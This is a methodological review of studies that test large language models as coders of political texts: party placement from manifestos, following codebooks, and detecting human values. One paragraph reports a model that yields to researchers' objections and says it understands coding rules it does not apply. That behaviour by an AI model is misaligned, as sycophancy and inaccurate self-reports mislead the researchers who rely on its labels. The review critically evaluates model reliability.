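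The replies show that the text matters, at least on some issues, but they don't show how much the models rely on recall for the others. A stricter test would remove the names before the models write their summaries, and would rewrite some manifestos to take the opposite position from the one the party is known for. A model that relies on the text should place the party according to the rewritten position.

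Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* (2026), ran another check with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had it rate how important various issues were in each of 246 manifestos, including defending the planet against asteroids, which no manifesto was likely to mention. In conversation, Gemini describes this as a very important problem, but it rated its importance at zero in every manifesto. The result shows that the model didn't add a topic missing from the text, but it doesn't rule out that information about the parties from its training affected its other ratings, because no party has a reputation on asteroids.

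Benoit and Laver advise against asking models about parties without giving them a document. The answers are usually plausible, but nobody can check them because they can't be traced to their evidence.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) ask the model to place each sentence of a document separately on a scale from 0 to 100, without summarizing the document first. The model can answer "NA" if a sentence has no bearing on the question, and the document's position is the average of the remaining scores. The final version, published in 2025, tested models available in May 2024, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.

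On economic and social policy in 18 British manifestos, the best models' results correlated with experts' at above 0.90. These experts had scored the sentences of the manifestos themselves, so the benchmark depends much less on reputation than a survey does. The correlations were also high among manifestos from the same party. A model that knew only that Labour is left of centre would give every Labour manifesto about the same score, and couldn't tell which ones were further left. (It might still know from other sources that the party had moved.)

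The study also included 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, all posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 had to rely on their wording and its general knowledge of American politics. The tweets could, however, be in the training data of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also tested. Those data run to December 2023, after volunteers had rated the tweets. On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four or more human raters.

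Le Mens and Gallego found that submitting a whole manifesto in one prompt gave worse results than averaging the scores of its sentences. Benoit and colleagues similarly saw worse results when they left out the summaries. Scoring sentences and summarizing both turn a long document into something a model can handle. Sentence scores are easier to check because a researcher can see which passages moved a party's score to the left or right. A summary preserves context that an isolated sentence lacks, but its errors are harder to spot.

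Agreement with human coding depends heavily on the choice of model. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (Ncib, 2025) compared 12 models and model variants on 13,304 sentences from British manifestos. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash came closest to the human coding. Supervised classifiers came next, and did better with 800 to 1,000 training examples than with fewer. Small general-purpose classifiers with no training for the task did worst. Their scores often correlated negatively with the human scores, meaning they tended to place left-wing texts to the right of right-wing ones.

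Ncib's sentences come from the same published collection of expert-coded British manifestos that Le Mens and Gallego used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. British parties are also among the most written-about in the world, which makes them an easy case for language models.

### The right order at the wrong level

Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, applied sentence scoring to the 2024 European Parliament election with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside GPT-4o. The models scored each sentence from 0 to 5 for its support for environmental protection and for climate policy. For the 25 parties matched with the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, the models' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.82 on the environment and 0.86 on climate. But the models rated the parties as greener than the experts did, by an average of 0.74 points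 on the environment and 0.83 on climate. On climate, only 39% of parties received a score within one standard deviation of the experts' average.

Both results can be true because, as with two groups of experts, a constant difference leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose experts place three parties at 1, 2 and 4, and a model places them at 1.8, 2.8 and 4.8. The correlation formula subtracts each coder's average, about 2.33 for the experts and 3.13 for the model, which leaves −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67 in both cases. The correlation is therefore a perfect 1, although the model places every party 0.8 points too high. Correlation also ignores uniform stretching and squeezing, so a model that halved every distance between parties would still get a perfect score, while making politics look much less polarised than it is.

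Corti and Siraj attribute the shift mainly to the manifestos, in which parties promise more than experts expect them to do. Benoit and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own models, which also placed parties further towards the green end than the experts did. But at least part of the shift must come from the models or how they were used, because the average shift on climate ranged from 0.51 to 1.12 points across models that read the same sentences. One possible cause is the models' scale, which has no neutral midpoint, so its middle may not mean the same as the middle of the experts' scale.

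A constant shift doesn't change how parties rank within one election, but it becomes a problem when a researcher combines sources. Someone who compared expert scores from 2019 with model scores from 2024 could conclude that Europe's parties had become much greener when nothing had changed. Subtracting the average shift would help only if the shift were the same for all kinds of party, and 25 parties are too few to establish that. It can't be exactly the same for all, because a party that experts place at 4.8 has almost no room to move up.

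The study also shows that how readily a model gives a score can vary. In the study by Benoit and colleagues, GPT-4o had produced the summaries with the fewest "NA" scores. Here, the same version treated only 4% of the sentences as relevant to either issue, while Claude and Gemini treated about a quarter as relevant. The recall objection applies here too, because the prompts included each party's name, though they also instructed the models not to rely on it.

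Priorities are harder to recover than positions. When Benoit and Laver had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide a fixed total among the six issues by importance, its figures had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts', ranging from 0.24 for social policy to 0.81 for the environment. Shares calculated from the Manifesto Project's hand-coded sentences had the same average correlation with the experts' figures. The model and the human coders both gave economic and social policy more weight than the experts did, probably because manifestos discuss these subjects at length whatever the party cares about most.

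Tests outside Europe and the United States mostly measure models' recall. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties had emphasized various issues in their manifestos, without providing any text. When asked which of a country's four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with at most 22% for always naming the same party. But when they had to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always giving the lowest level. Most of their errors overstated the emphasis. The models could use the scale itself, since they answered 96% of these questions correctly when the prompt included the right levels.

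The study measured emphasis rather than position, but it suggests that models can learn how parties compare without learning where any of them stands. If so, ranking the parties correctly is poor evidence that a model based its scores on the manifestos, and accurate scores are better evidence. On taxes, social questions, immigration and European integration, the scores from the models that Benoit and colleagues tested had roughly the same order and distribution as the experts' scores.

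*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) also relies on recall. It prompts a panel of models to score political actors in regions with little data, and to give a best estimate, marked as low-confidence, even for unfamiliar actors. A new source of data would be most useful in these regions, but models have also had the least to learn from there. Giving the models local manifestos would reduce their dependence on recall, and specialists who had read the same manifestos could then check the scores.

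## Can models apply a researcher's codebook as people do?

A model can misread many passages and still place a party correctly, because some of its errors cancel out. But research on values and priorities often depends on the labels of individual passages, and a codebook's rules for these labels can depart from ordinary language. Nakamura and colleagues reprint a codebook for political violence in Pakistan that covers a mob beating police officers who had raided a gambling den. Most people would call that a riot, but the correct label is "violent political demonstration" because the codebook generally reserves "riot" for clashes that don't involve state forces.

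A language model is trained on a vast number of texts that use the word "riot", but it gets the codebook's definition only from the prompt. If it applies the ordinary meaning instead, it will make the same error in every case where the two meanings differ.

### The definition or the word?

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) tests whether models follow the definitions they receive. It gives the example of two projects that count protests, only one of which includes labour strikes. A model that ignored the definitions would produce the same counts for both, and at least one set would be wrong.

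The study used three codebooks and English texts that people had already coded. One codebook covered violence in Pakistan, another covered types of protest in the United States, and the third was a version of the Manifesto Project's scheme with 142 labels. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and OLMo 7B. All four date from 2024 or earlier and are small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

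Before measuring accuracy, Halterman and Keith ran simple checks with the Pakistan codebook. They tested whether a model returned only labels that exist in the codebook, could name the label when given a definition copied from the codebook, and could label the codebook's own examples. All the models except OLMo did well. But when the researchers listed the same categories in a different order, every model changed some of its answers.

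The researchers gave Llama 8B and Mistral 7B three harder tests of whether the models used the codebook's definitions. In one, they added an arbitrary rule to the codebook, for example that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses elephants, and added a phrase such as "We support elephants" to some documents. A model should withhold the label only when both the rule and the phrase are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly in all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document, and both models did poorly.

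In another test, Halterman and Keith replaced the label names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1". In the last test, they shuffled the names, so that the definition of a riot might come under the label "assassination". A coder who follows the definitions should then label a clash between two crowds "assassination". Both models became less accurate in both tests, so part of their accuracy had come from the names alone. Halterman and Keith report no human scores on these tests, and people might also make mistakes when the names are shuffled. The elephant test is better evidence, because a careful person should find it easy.

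The table shows how well the two models reproduced the human labels. The scores are weighted F1, an average of the categories' F1 scores that gives more weight to common categories, so failures on rare categories lower the score less than they would in macro-F1.

| | Violence in Pakistan | US protests | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 12 | 8 | 142 |
| Words in the codebook | 1,614 | 608 | 3,910 |
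| Words in a typical text | 28 | 437 | 16 |
| Always giving the most common label | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Llama 8B, zero-shot | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B, after training | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Halterman and Keith had hoped for scores above 0.7, which no zero-shot score reached. The protest scores look like the best of the three, but one label is so common in the protest texts that a program giving it to every text would score 0.51.

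The researchers obtained these scores after reorganising the codebooks to give each category a definition, clarifications and, where available, examples. With the original protest codebook, Llama scored 0.48, which is worse than always giving the most common label. Reorganising the manifesto codebook made almost no difference.

They also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones Mistral needed. Mistral scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.20 with only the label names and definitions, and 0.29 with only the label names. The increase after removing the definitions is hard to explain if Mistral was applying them.

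Halterman and Keith then read some of Mistral's answers. In one case, it labelled a manifesto statement favouring education spending as support for the welfare state "or" support for education, although the codebook's welfare entry explicitly excludes education. In another, it chose "rally" for a news report that used that word in its first sentence but described what the codebook defines as a demonstration.

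Many of the manifesto failures were more basic. In a sample of 62 answers, 45% broke the instructions, for example by giving several labels or inventing one. Only about a fifth of the rest were correct. The researchers judged the human label wrong in 8% of the sample, so errors in the human labels explain only a small part of the low score.

### What further training changed

Halterman and Keith next trained the models on human-coded examples, each containing the whole codebook, a text and the correct label. To save memory, they stored the models' weights at lower precision and trained a small set of additional weights, equal to about 0.5% of the total.

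Training on nearly 21,000 examples raised Mistral's score for coding violence in Pakistan from 0.53 to 0.82, and Llama did almost as well. The gain on protests was much smaller, possibly because those texts are much longer. On manifestos, Mistral's score more than doubled but reached only 0.38. The 8,081 manifesto training examples averaged about 57 per label, with fewer for rare labels. Manifestoberta, the Manifesto Project's own classifier, was trained on about 200 times as many examples.

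Training helps a model reproduce a project's labels, but the model may be learning patterns in the coders' past decisions instead of the codebook's rules. It could learn that attacks on police are rarely labeled "riot" without using the rule that excludes them. Halterman and Keith ran the elephant and label-name tests on the models before training, so the higher scores after training don't show that the models had become better at following a codebook. If a researcher changes a definition, a model that has learned past patterns instead of the rules may keep applying the old one.

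### Newer models on fourteen studies

Nakamura and colleagues reached a much more favourable result with a wider range of models. They took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each concept. The texts included United Nations speeches, World Bank loan conditions, manifesto statements and medieval advice to rulers. The coder had to decide only whether each text fitted the concept.

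Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and the three researchers coded the texts using the same codebooks. The researchers were all doctoral students with training in political science. They tested whether a model agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other, rather than assuming the human labels were correct.

Agreement between the human coders varied widely. Alpha was 0.87 for whether a campaign message attacked an opponent, but −0.02, no better than chance, for whether a parliamentary speech used emotive language. The researchers therefore divided the studies into two groups of seven. In the more reliable group, human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders. In the other group, human alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44.

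The models also tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that people disagreed on. Two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time where the three people were unanimous, and about 25% of the time where they were split. When the people split two to one, the average model gave the majority's label only about two thirds of the time.

Five specialists with doctorates coded 20 texts on climate security and 20 on fiscal policy, split evenly between those the models had agreed on most and least. On the easier texts, two specialists gave the same label 93% of the time, and a model matched a specialist 90% of the time. On the harder texts, these figures fell to 60% and 56%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

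The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, online participants without specialist training, who each coded 20 texts. They agreed with the three researchers much less than the recent models did. On the easier of the texts that the specialists coded, two crowd workers gave the same label only 60% of the time. Inattention probably explains this better than the difficulty of the texts, because everyone else found them easy.

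### What agreement leaves open

Nakamura and colleagues' results support the claim that recent models agree with the three human coders about as much as the coders agree with one another when all use the same brief instructions. The researchers go further than these results support when they call people and models "observationally equivalent" and see little reason to prefer careful human coders for the quality of their labels alone.

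The three people had no training in the tasks, coded no practice texts and did not discuss hard cases. This was deliberate, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. But trained teams do discuss hard cases, and the paper acknowledges that such a team would probably have agreed more. The study therefore can't show that models match trained coders.

The codebooks also made the task harder than it needed to be. GPT-5.5 drafted them from the published articles, under instructions to keep each definition and rule to ten words, and the researchers then checked and corrected them. Some rules identify a difficult case but don't specify how to code it. For climate security, the entry for borderline cases simply lists threats from rising seas "without security jurisdiction". If an island state's delegate warns that the ocean will swallow the country, coders could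 reasonably disagree about whether the text counts. The researchers later wrote a longer version that settles such cases by counting a text if it presents the harm as a direct threat to security or survival and conveys urgency.

GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage in applying rules it had drafted. That advantage can't explain the overall result, though, since models from several other companies also reached the human range.

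A bigger problem is that a model can seem successful because it matches a low level of agreement between people. If two people's labels have an alpha of 0.28, at least one person is often not applying the concept as the researcher meant it. A model that agrees with them equally well may be just as unreliable.

A model could score higher than the human figure. If every text has a correct label and people make independent errors, a coder who made no errors would agree with each person more than the people agree with one another, because only one side of each comparison would contain errors. That agreement would be roughly the square root of the human figure, or about 0.78 for the more reliable studies and 0.53 for the others. The recent models score below both, so they may still be making many errors. If some texts have no single correct label, this limit doesn't apply, but then neither people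 nor models can be accurate on those texts in the usual sense.

A model can also agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be biased. Suppose 100 sentences include 20 that clearly appeal to security, 60 that clearly don't and 20 borderline cases. Two people each mark the clear appeals and half the borderline cases, choosing independently, so we expect them to disagree on 10 sentences. A model marks the clear appeals and all 20 borderline cases, so it also disagrees with each person on 10. Alpha is about 0.76 between the two people and 0.78 between either person and the model, even though the model puts the share of security appeals at 40% and both people put it at 30%. Studies of priorities depend on these shares, so researchers need to compare the model's shares with people's as well as measure agreement.

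The overlap between human and model disagreement shows that the models weren't failing at random. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to ambiguous texts and rules, which is plausible, but a text can also be hard without being ambiguous. Sarcasm, for instance, may mislead several readers even though its meaning is clear to anyone who knows the context. Having experts recheck the disputed texts would help to distinguish ambiguous texts from those that are only hard. In the small specialist test, many of the texts remained disputed.

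The paper recommends running several models and having people check the texts on which the models disagree. This should find weak rules efficiently, but it will miss errors that the models share. On the easier texts in the specialist test, the models agreed with one another 99% of the time but with the specialists only 90% of the time. Researchers who use this method should also have people check a random sample of the texts on which all the models agree.

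### Does a better codebook help?

The best evidence that unclear rules cause some of the disagreement is the rewritten codebook mentioned earlier, which raised human alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. Coders had to decide whether American government documents from Cold War crises dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters, and many documents discuss both. One of the researchers wrote the new codebook, which has clearer definitions, guidance for mixed cases and sample texts.

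Part of the gain could come from practice, since the three people had already coded these 100 texts and one of them had written the new rules. But the models had no memory of the first round, and most of the recent ones also moved closer to the human labels, with several reaching an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. This supports the claim that the rules helped, although the models could also have appeared to improve because the human labels had become more consistent. Comparing the models' labels from both rounds with the original study's human labels, which stay fixed, can separate these explanations. If the models also moved closer to those labels, the new rules must have improved the models' own coding.

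Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the fuller codebook. Halterman and Keith also found that small models had trouble with detailed instructions. A researcher who tests only a small model might conclude that the extra rules were a mistake, even though they would help people and larger models.

### Coding from policy documents

In policy research, someone often has to search many documents for the relevant evidence before coding it, whereas the coders described so far were each given a short text to label. The Pew Research Center's study of restrictions on religion, for example, covers 198 countries and territories. Five trained coders typically spend about four months reading constitutions, government publications and reports by human rights groups to answer more than 30 questions about each country. Two people independently review every law, policy or event and then resolve their differences.

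*Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Bestvater, 2026) describes two experiments with AI tools in coding this data. Coders spend most of their time searching for evidence, so Pew used the tools to find and summarise it and had people choose the codes.

In the first experiment, from December 2024 to February 2025, the team loaded its standard sources for each country into Google's NotebookLM and asked it questions from the codebook, including every question for Germany, Iceland, Jamaica, Nigeria and Singapore. In the second, in July and August 2025, the team looked for evidence without a set list of sources, using Nexis+ AI, which searches a database of licensed news articles. The team compared both tools' summaries with earlier human coding, and coders checked every citation.

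The design separates errors in applying a rule from failures to find the law the rule applies to. Those failures are easy to overlook because a missed restriction looks the same in the data as no restriction. Checking citations catches false evidence but not missing evidence, so the comparison with earlier human coding is important. Evidence can also go missing whenever a model summarises a document before coding it, as in the party placements by Benoit and colleagues.

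Pew's human coders also settle disagreements by discussing them, which may work poorly with a model. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Wenn die KI zu allem Ja sagt* ("When AI says yes to everything", 2026) summarises a study in the *International Journal of Qualitative Methods* in which researchers used a language model to code scientific literature. When human coders disagreed, they talked until they reached a shared interpretation, but the model tended to replace its own suggestion with the researchers'. It also described their rules as perfectly understandable but failed to apply them.

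If a model changes its labels whenever a person objects, agreement after discussion shows only that the model is compliant. Researchers should therefore record its labels before anyone comments on them and calculate agreement from those. They should also be wary of asking a model whether it understands the codebook, because its answers on test passages are much better evidence.

The model often chose a plainly wrong category when it should have used the "n/a" option for uncertain cases. For example, it repeatedly chose the healthcare sector for a study of how generative AI can help autistic employees, although the abstract never mentioned healthcare. The researchers suspect that it associated autism with illness. As in Mistral's mistake with "rally", the model seems to have followed a familiar association instead of the text and the rules.

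The study found that models gave good results fairly quickly on simple classification and extracting specific information. Tasks with many categories, implicit meanings or a need for context took far more work. The study covered research literature, so its findings may not carry over fully to policy documents, but coding a manifesto for values involves all three difficulties.

### Why do the studies reach different results?

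The obvious explanation is that models have improved. Nakamura and colleagues provide a fairly direct test, because they also applied Halterman and Keith's 12-category codebook for violence in Pakistan to 100 of the event summaries. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed more closely with the original human labels (alphas of 0.64 and 0.67) than the three political scientists did (an average of 0.46). Large models from 2026 can thus apply a long codebook that gave small models from 2024 serious trouble.

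Halterman and Keith published their data in 2025, so newer models may have seen some of it in training. The texts are summaries written by the project's own coders, who may have chosen words that fit their categories.

The models' age and size don't fully explain the difference in results, because both papers tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its zero-shot scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 in Halterman and Keith's tests, but in the 14 studies its agreement with people was in or near the human range. The tasks in those studies were much easier to follow. They had a yes-or-no answer and a few short rules, while Halterman and Keith's had up to 142 labels and nearly 4,000 words of instructions.

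Many of the concepts, such as taxes, gun control and public spending, also had their everyday meaning. A model could still do well on these without using the codebook. Unless a codebook's definition and the everyday meaning would lead to different labels, high agreement doesn't show that a model has followed the definition.

Which people the models are compared with also matters. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 210 Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off towns' debts to their suppliers. The models had to list and count the municipalities in each article, say whether it criticised a municipality's performance, and identify who made the criticism and whom it targeted. The models matched expert labels better than paid university students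 did on every measure, and they still did better when the researchers kept only the more competent half of the students.

These are full-length articles, and some questions require knowledge of Spanish institutions, such as the difference between Barcelona's city and provincial governments. The result is good evidence that models from 2023 and 2024 could replace students hired for this kind of work. It doesn't show that they could replace the experts, whose careful joint decisions were the standard for comparison. The questions also mostly concern who did what, and rarely require definitions that conflict with ordinary usage.

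Larger models have also produced unfavourable results. In summer 2025, the survey firm Langer Research used a leading AI tool to code open-ended answers from a 2024 poll on education in Texas. The tool misclassified answers, missed their tone or direction, and needed so much supervision that using it didn't save time. Survey answers differ from policy texts, but a tool that can't tell praise from complaint would also fail at coding positions.

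The studies suggest that current large models can apply many codebooks about as well as a careful person without special training, especially when the labels are few and mean roughly what they appear to mean. There is much less evidence that they can do this with long schemes that have technical definitions, including the scheme that matters most for measuring priorities.

Nakamura and colleagues tested models on manifestos, but only with two or three labels. In one task, coders sorted sentences from British manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, using the codebook from the crowd-coding study by Benoit, Conway and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original expert coders at an alpha of about 0.44, while the experts averaged 0.45 among themselves. In another task, coders looked for nostalgia in translated manifestos from across Europe. GPT-5.5 reached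 0.54 and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.57, compared with 0.56 among the original human coders. The models did about as well as the people on both tasks, but all these alphas are below the commonly cited reliability threshold of 0.667.

Halterman and Keith tested models on the far more detailed Manifesto Project scheme, but the models were small and had to code each short statement without the surrounding paragraph that human coders read. Their score of 0.19 is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full context. The small models' failure is compatible with the large models' success on simpler tasks, and neither result shows how well a large model would measure a manifesto's priorities.

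A better test would give current models the full scheme and the surrounding text, and have several trained coders label the same passages independently. It should include passages where the handbook overrides the ordinary reading, such as the promise of tax incentives for farmers, which the handbook places under agriculture. A model that puts it there might be following the rule or just responding to the word "farmers". If researchers then reverse the rule and the model moves the promise to the tax incentives category, they can be much more confident that it is using the codebook.

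## Can models recognise the values a text appeals to?

A text can appeal to a value without naming it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, describe a text in which a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its living standards. A classifier given only this sentence labelled it benevolence–caring, perhaps because it concerns people's welfare. The reference label was societal security, which in the study's guidance includes economic stability. If the minister had said that the country must take in refugees because everyone deserves protection, the value would probably be universalism–concern. Both arguments favour immigration, so the coder has to work out why the speaker favours it.

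### Why values are harder to code than topics

People in different places express the same value differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people in Brazil associated protecting the environment with saving water, while people in Britain associated it with recycling. One sentence can also fit two neighbouring values. "We will put more police on your street" could express personal security, because it concerns the reader's own surroundings, or societal security, because it concerns law and order.

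A text may also mention a value that its author doesn't share. In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a German Christian Democrat who told parliament that the Greens had been calling for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. The Greens made the appeal to fairness, but a coder who only looked for value words would credit it to the Christian Democrats.

About half the sentences in ValuesML, the expert-coded corpus of news articles and manifestos, express no value. For example, one reports that house prices rose by less than 1% in a year. When given this sentence alone, Yeste and Rosso's classifier labelled it "achievement", apparently because of the language about rising prices.

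Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained a classifier to decide only whether a sentence expresses any value. It reached an F1 of 0.74, a modest improvement over simply marking every sentence as expressing a value, which would score about 0.67 because about 51% of the test sentences express one.

### The ValueEval'24 competition

*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports on ValueEval'24, a competition in which nine teams built systems to find Schwartz's 19 values in ValuesML. The organisers provided 60% of the sentences for training and 20% for adjusting the systems, then tested the systems on the remaining 20%. Teams could use the texts in the nine original languages or in English machine translation.

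| System | Texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | Original languages | 0.39 |
| Second-best classifier | Original languages | 0.35 |
| Best classifiers on translations | English translations | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | English translations | 0.25 |
| Organisers' simple classifier | English translations | 0.24 |
| Random labels | English translations | 0.06 |

Translation may destroy information about values, but the winning system had other advantages. It used a larger model than most of its rivals, and it took account of the two preceding sentences and the values it had found in them. The original language also shows which team of experts coded a text. The Hebrew team marked values far more often than the others, so a classifier can improve its score by marking them more often in Hebrew texts. Some of the gap between 0.39 and 0.28 may therefore come from learning the teams'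 habits.

The GPT-4o result comes from Mishra and Morren's *Eric Fromm at Touché* (2024). They gave the model the value descriptions from the coders' guide and told it to choose at most one value per sentence. This limit can't explain much of the low score, since only 6% of sentences have more than one value.

GPT-4o failed on different values from the classifiers. It scored 0.15 on humility, which occurs in about one sentence in 500, while the two best classifiers scored zero. A classifier can hardly learn a value from so few examples, whereas a prompted model can use the definition. GPT-4o scored only 0.09 on power–resources, a much more common value that covers control over wealth, while the winner scored 0.49. This may be because the experts applied the label to many routine statements about money and business that someone relying only on the definition would not mark.

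The organisers also tested whether systems could tell if a sentence presented a value as attained (fulfilled) or constrained (under threat). They scored this only for values the sentence expressed. The best systems reached 0.83, compared with 0.52 for random answers. Identifying the value is evidently much harder than making this judgement.

Systems that do well on one kind of text may do badly on another. The previous year's competition used short arguments, and *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) reports F1 scores as high as 0.87 for the value of protecting nature. That year's best system scored 0.56 overall, but only 0.20 when Kiesel and colleagues ran it on the 2024 news articles and manifestos without retraining it. Values are much rarer in these texts and are probably worded differently too.

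### Does more context help, or better definitions?

The competition teams varied many things at once, so their results don't show which choices mattered. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso changed one thing at a time. They used the English translations of ValuesML to compare two DeBERTa classifiers with three prompted models. The classifiers have 184 million and 435 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The prompted models are Gemma 3 (12 billion), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion).

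Each model labelled the same 14,569 test sentences under three conditions: the sentence alone, with up to two neighbouring sentences on either side, and with the full document. The classifiers received only as much of a long document as would fit around the sentence. The experts who coded the corpus had read whole texts, which gave good reason to expect context to help.

The researchers then repeated each test with extra guidance. They wrote 58 short notes on Schwartz's values: 19 definitions, 25 coding guidelines and 14 explanations of how values differ or relate. A program without access to the correct labels added to each input the two notes closest to it in meaning. The table shows macro-F1 without and with these notes.

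| Model | Sentence alone | + notes | Nearby sentences | + notes | Full document | + notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | **0.314** |
| DeBERTa large | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | **0.241** | 0.202 | 0.220 |

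The best classifier scored 0.314 and the best prompted model 0.241, although the prompted model is more than 600 times as large. Full documents helped both classifiers but lowered the scores of all three prompted models, Qwen's most of all. Yeste and Rosso suggest that a long document adds unrelated material. A classifier can learn from thousands of examples how to use the surrounding text, but a prompted model has only its instructions.

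When the smaller classifier received the document instead of the sentence alone, its macro-F1 rose only from 0.260 to 0.285, but its set of labels changed for 53% of the sentences. Among those sentences, the new set was fully correct in 25% of cases, the old set had been fully correct in 18%, and neither was in the remaining 57%.

### The test with random notes

The notes raised every average score in the table by 0.013 to 0.030. But any text about values might have done the same by making the model more sensitive to them. To test this, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two chosen notes with two picked at random from the same 58.

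The random notes barely changed Gemma's score when it also had context, and raised it by only 0.008 when it had the sentence alone. The prompt already contained a one-line definition of all 19 values, so more general text about values added little. The relevant notes, which fitted the sentence, raised Gemma's score by a further 0.013 to 0.024.

The smaller classifier, by contrast, gained almost as much from random notes as from relevant ones when given full documents, scoring 0.285 without notes, 0.311 with random notes and 0.314 with relevant ones. The researchers had retrained it with random notes to make the comparison fair. They think it learned the general descriptions of the values by seeing the same 58 notes repeatedly during training. That is plausible, but all the random notes were about values. A test with notes on an unrelated subject would show whether their content mattered or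 whether varying the input simply made the training more effective.

Relevant notes can also cause errors. The program chose notes on societal security for the document with the minister's remark on immigration, and the classifier labelled that remark correctly when given the notes and the full document. In the same document, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better. Without the notes, the classifier correctly labelled this as conformity–rules, but with them it wrongly added societal security. The notes made the classifier more likely to assign the values they described wherever the topic seemed to fit.

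The program also had difficulty choosing the right notes. When it searched using only the sentence, at least one of the two notes it chose concerned a correct value for just 41% of the sentences that expressed a value. Current models could take all 58 notes in a single prompt, so the program would not need to choose. But the models might still not apply the relevant notes, given how little Gemma gained from general guidance.

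### Which values are hardest to detect?

For each value, the next table gives the best F1 that any model reached under any condition. These figures slightly overstate performance, because the best of many results on the same test sentences is partly due to luck.

| Value | Test sentences with this value | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 293 | 0.59 |
| Tradition | 196 | 0.46 |
| Security–societal | 1,151 | 0.45 |
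| Conformity–rules | 911 | 0.45 |
| Face | 267 | 0.26 |
| Self-direction–action | 512 | 0.21 |
| Humility | 30 | 0.18 |
| Self-direction–thought | 171 | 0.16 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 195 | 0.13 |

Rarity explains only some of this. Tradition and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) are equally rare, but the best score for tradition is more than three times the best score for conformity. Societal security is six times as common as tradition but no easier to detect.

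A better explanation is that some values are tied to particular topics. A sentence that appeals to protecting nature will usually mention the climate, pollution or wildlife, and one that appeals to tradition will often mention religion or heritage. Avoiding offence and the freedom to develop one's own ideas have no such vocabulary. A high score for nature is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises values, since a model that only recognised environmental topics would get many of the same sentences right.

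The low scores for self-direction matter for political research because freedom is among the values parties most often claim to defend. Someone who used these models to compare how often liberals and conservatives appeal to freedom would be relying on labels with an F1 of about 0.2.

Extra information helped with some of the difficult values. Full documents raised the smaller classifier's F1 by about 0.09 for face, the value of keeping up one's public image. This makes sense because a sentence about a politician's response may look neutral until the reader learns that it followed a scandal. The notes helped most with benevolence–caring, which is easy to confuse with universalism–concern.

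### What about newer models?

Yeste and Rosso's comparison favours the classifiers in several ways. The classifiers were trained on labels from the same teams that labelled the test texts, so they could learn those teams' habits as well as the values. Yeste and Rosso also used part of the corpus to set the confidence level at which a classifier marked a value. The prompted models were given no examples and had to answer without reasoning first. Yeste and Rosso therefore call the prompted models' scores "a floor".

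Adding examples to the prompt might not have closed the gap. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the same researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using prompts with and without examples and training the models on the task. All four did worse than a combination of classifiers that scored 0.332. But these models are small, and small models also have trouble applying codebooks that larger ones can follow.

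The three larger models in the comparison are also old. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Gemma 3 from 2025. No one appears to have published a test of a frontier or reasoning model from 2026 on Schwartz's values or moral foundations in political text. Researchers test such models on manifestos, but for other purposes. For instance, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to place British manifestos on economic and social policy.

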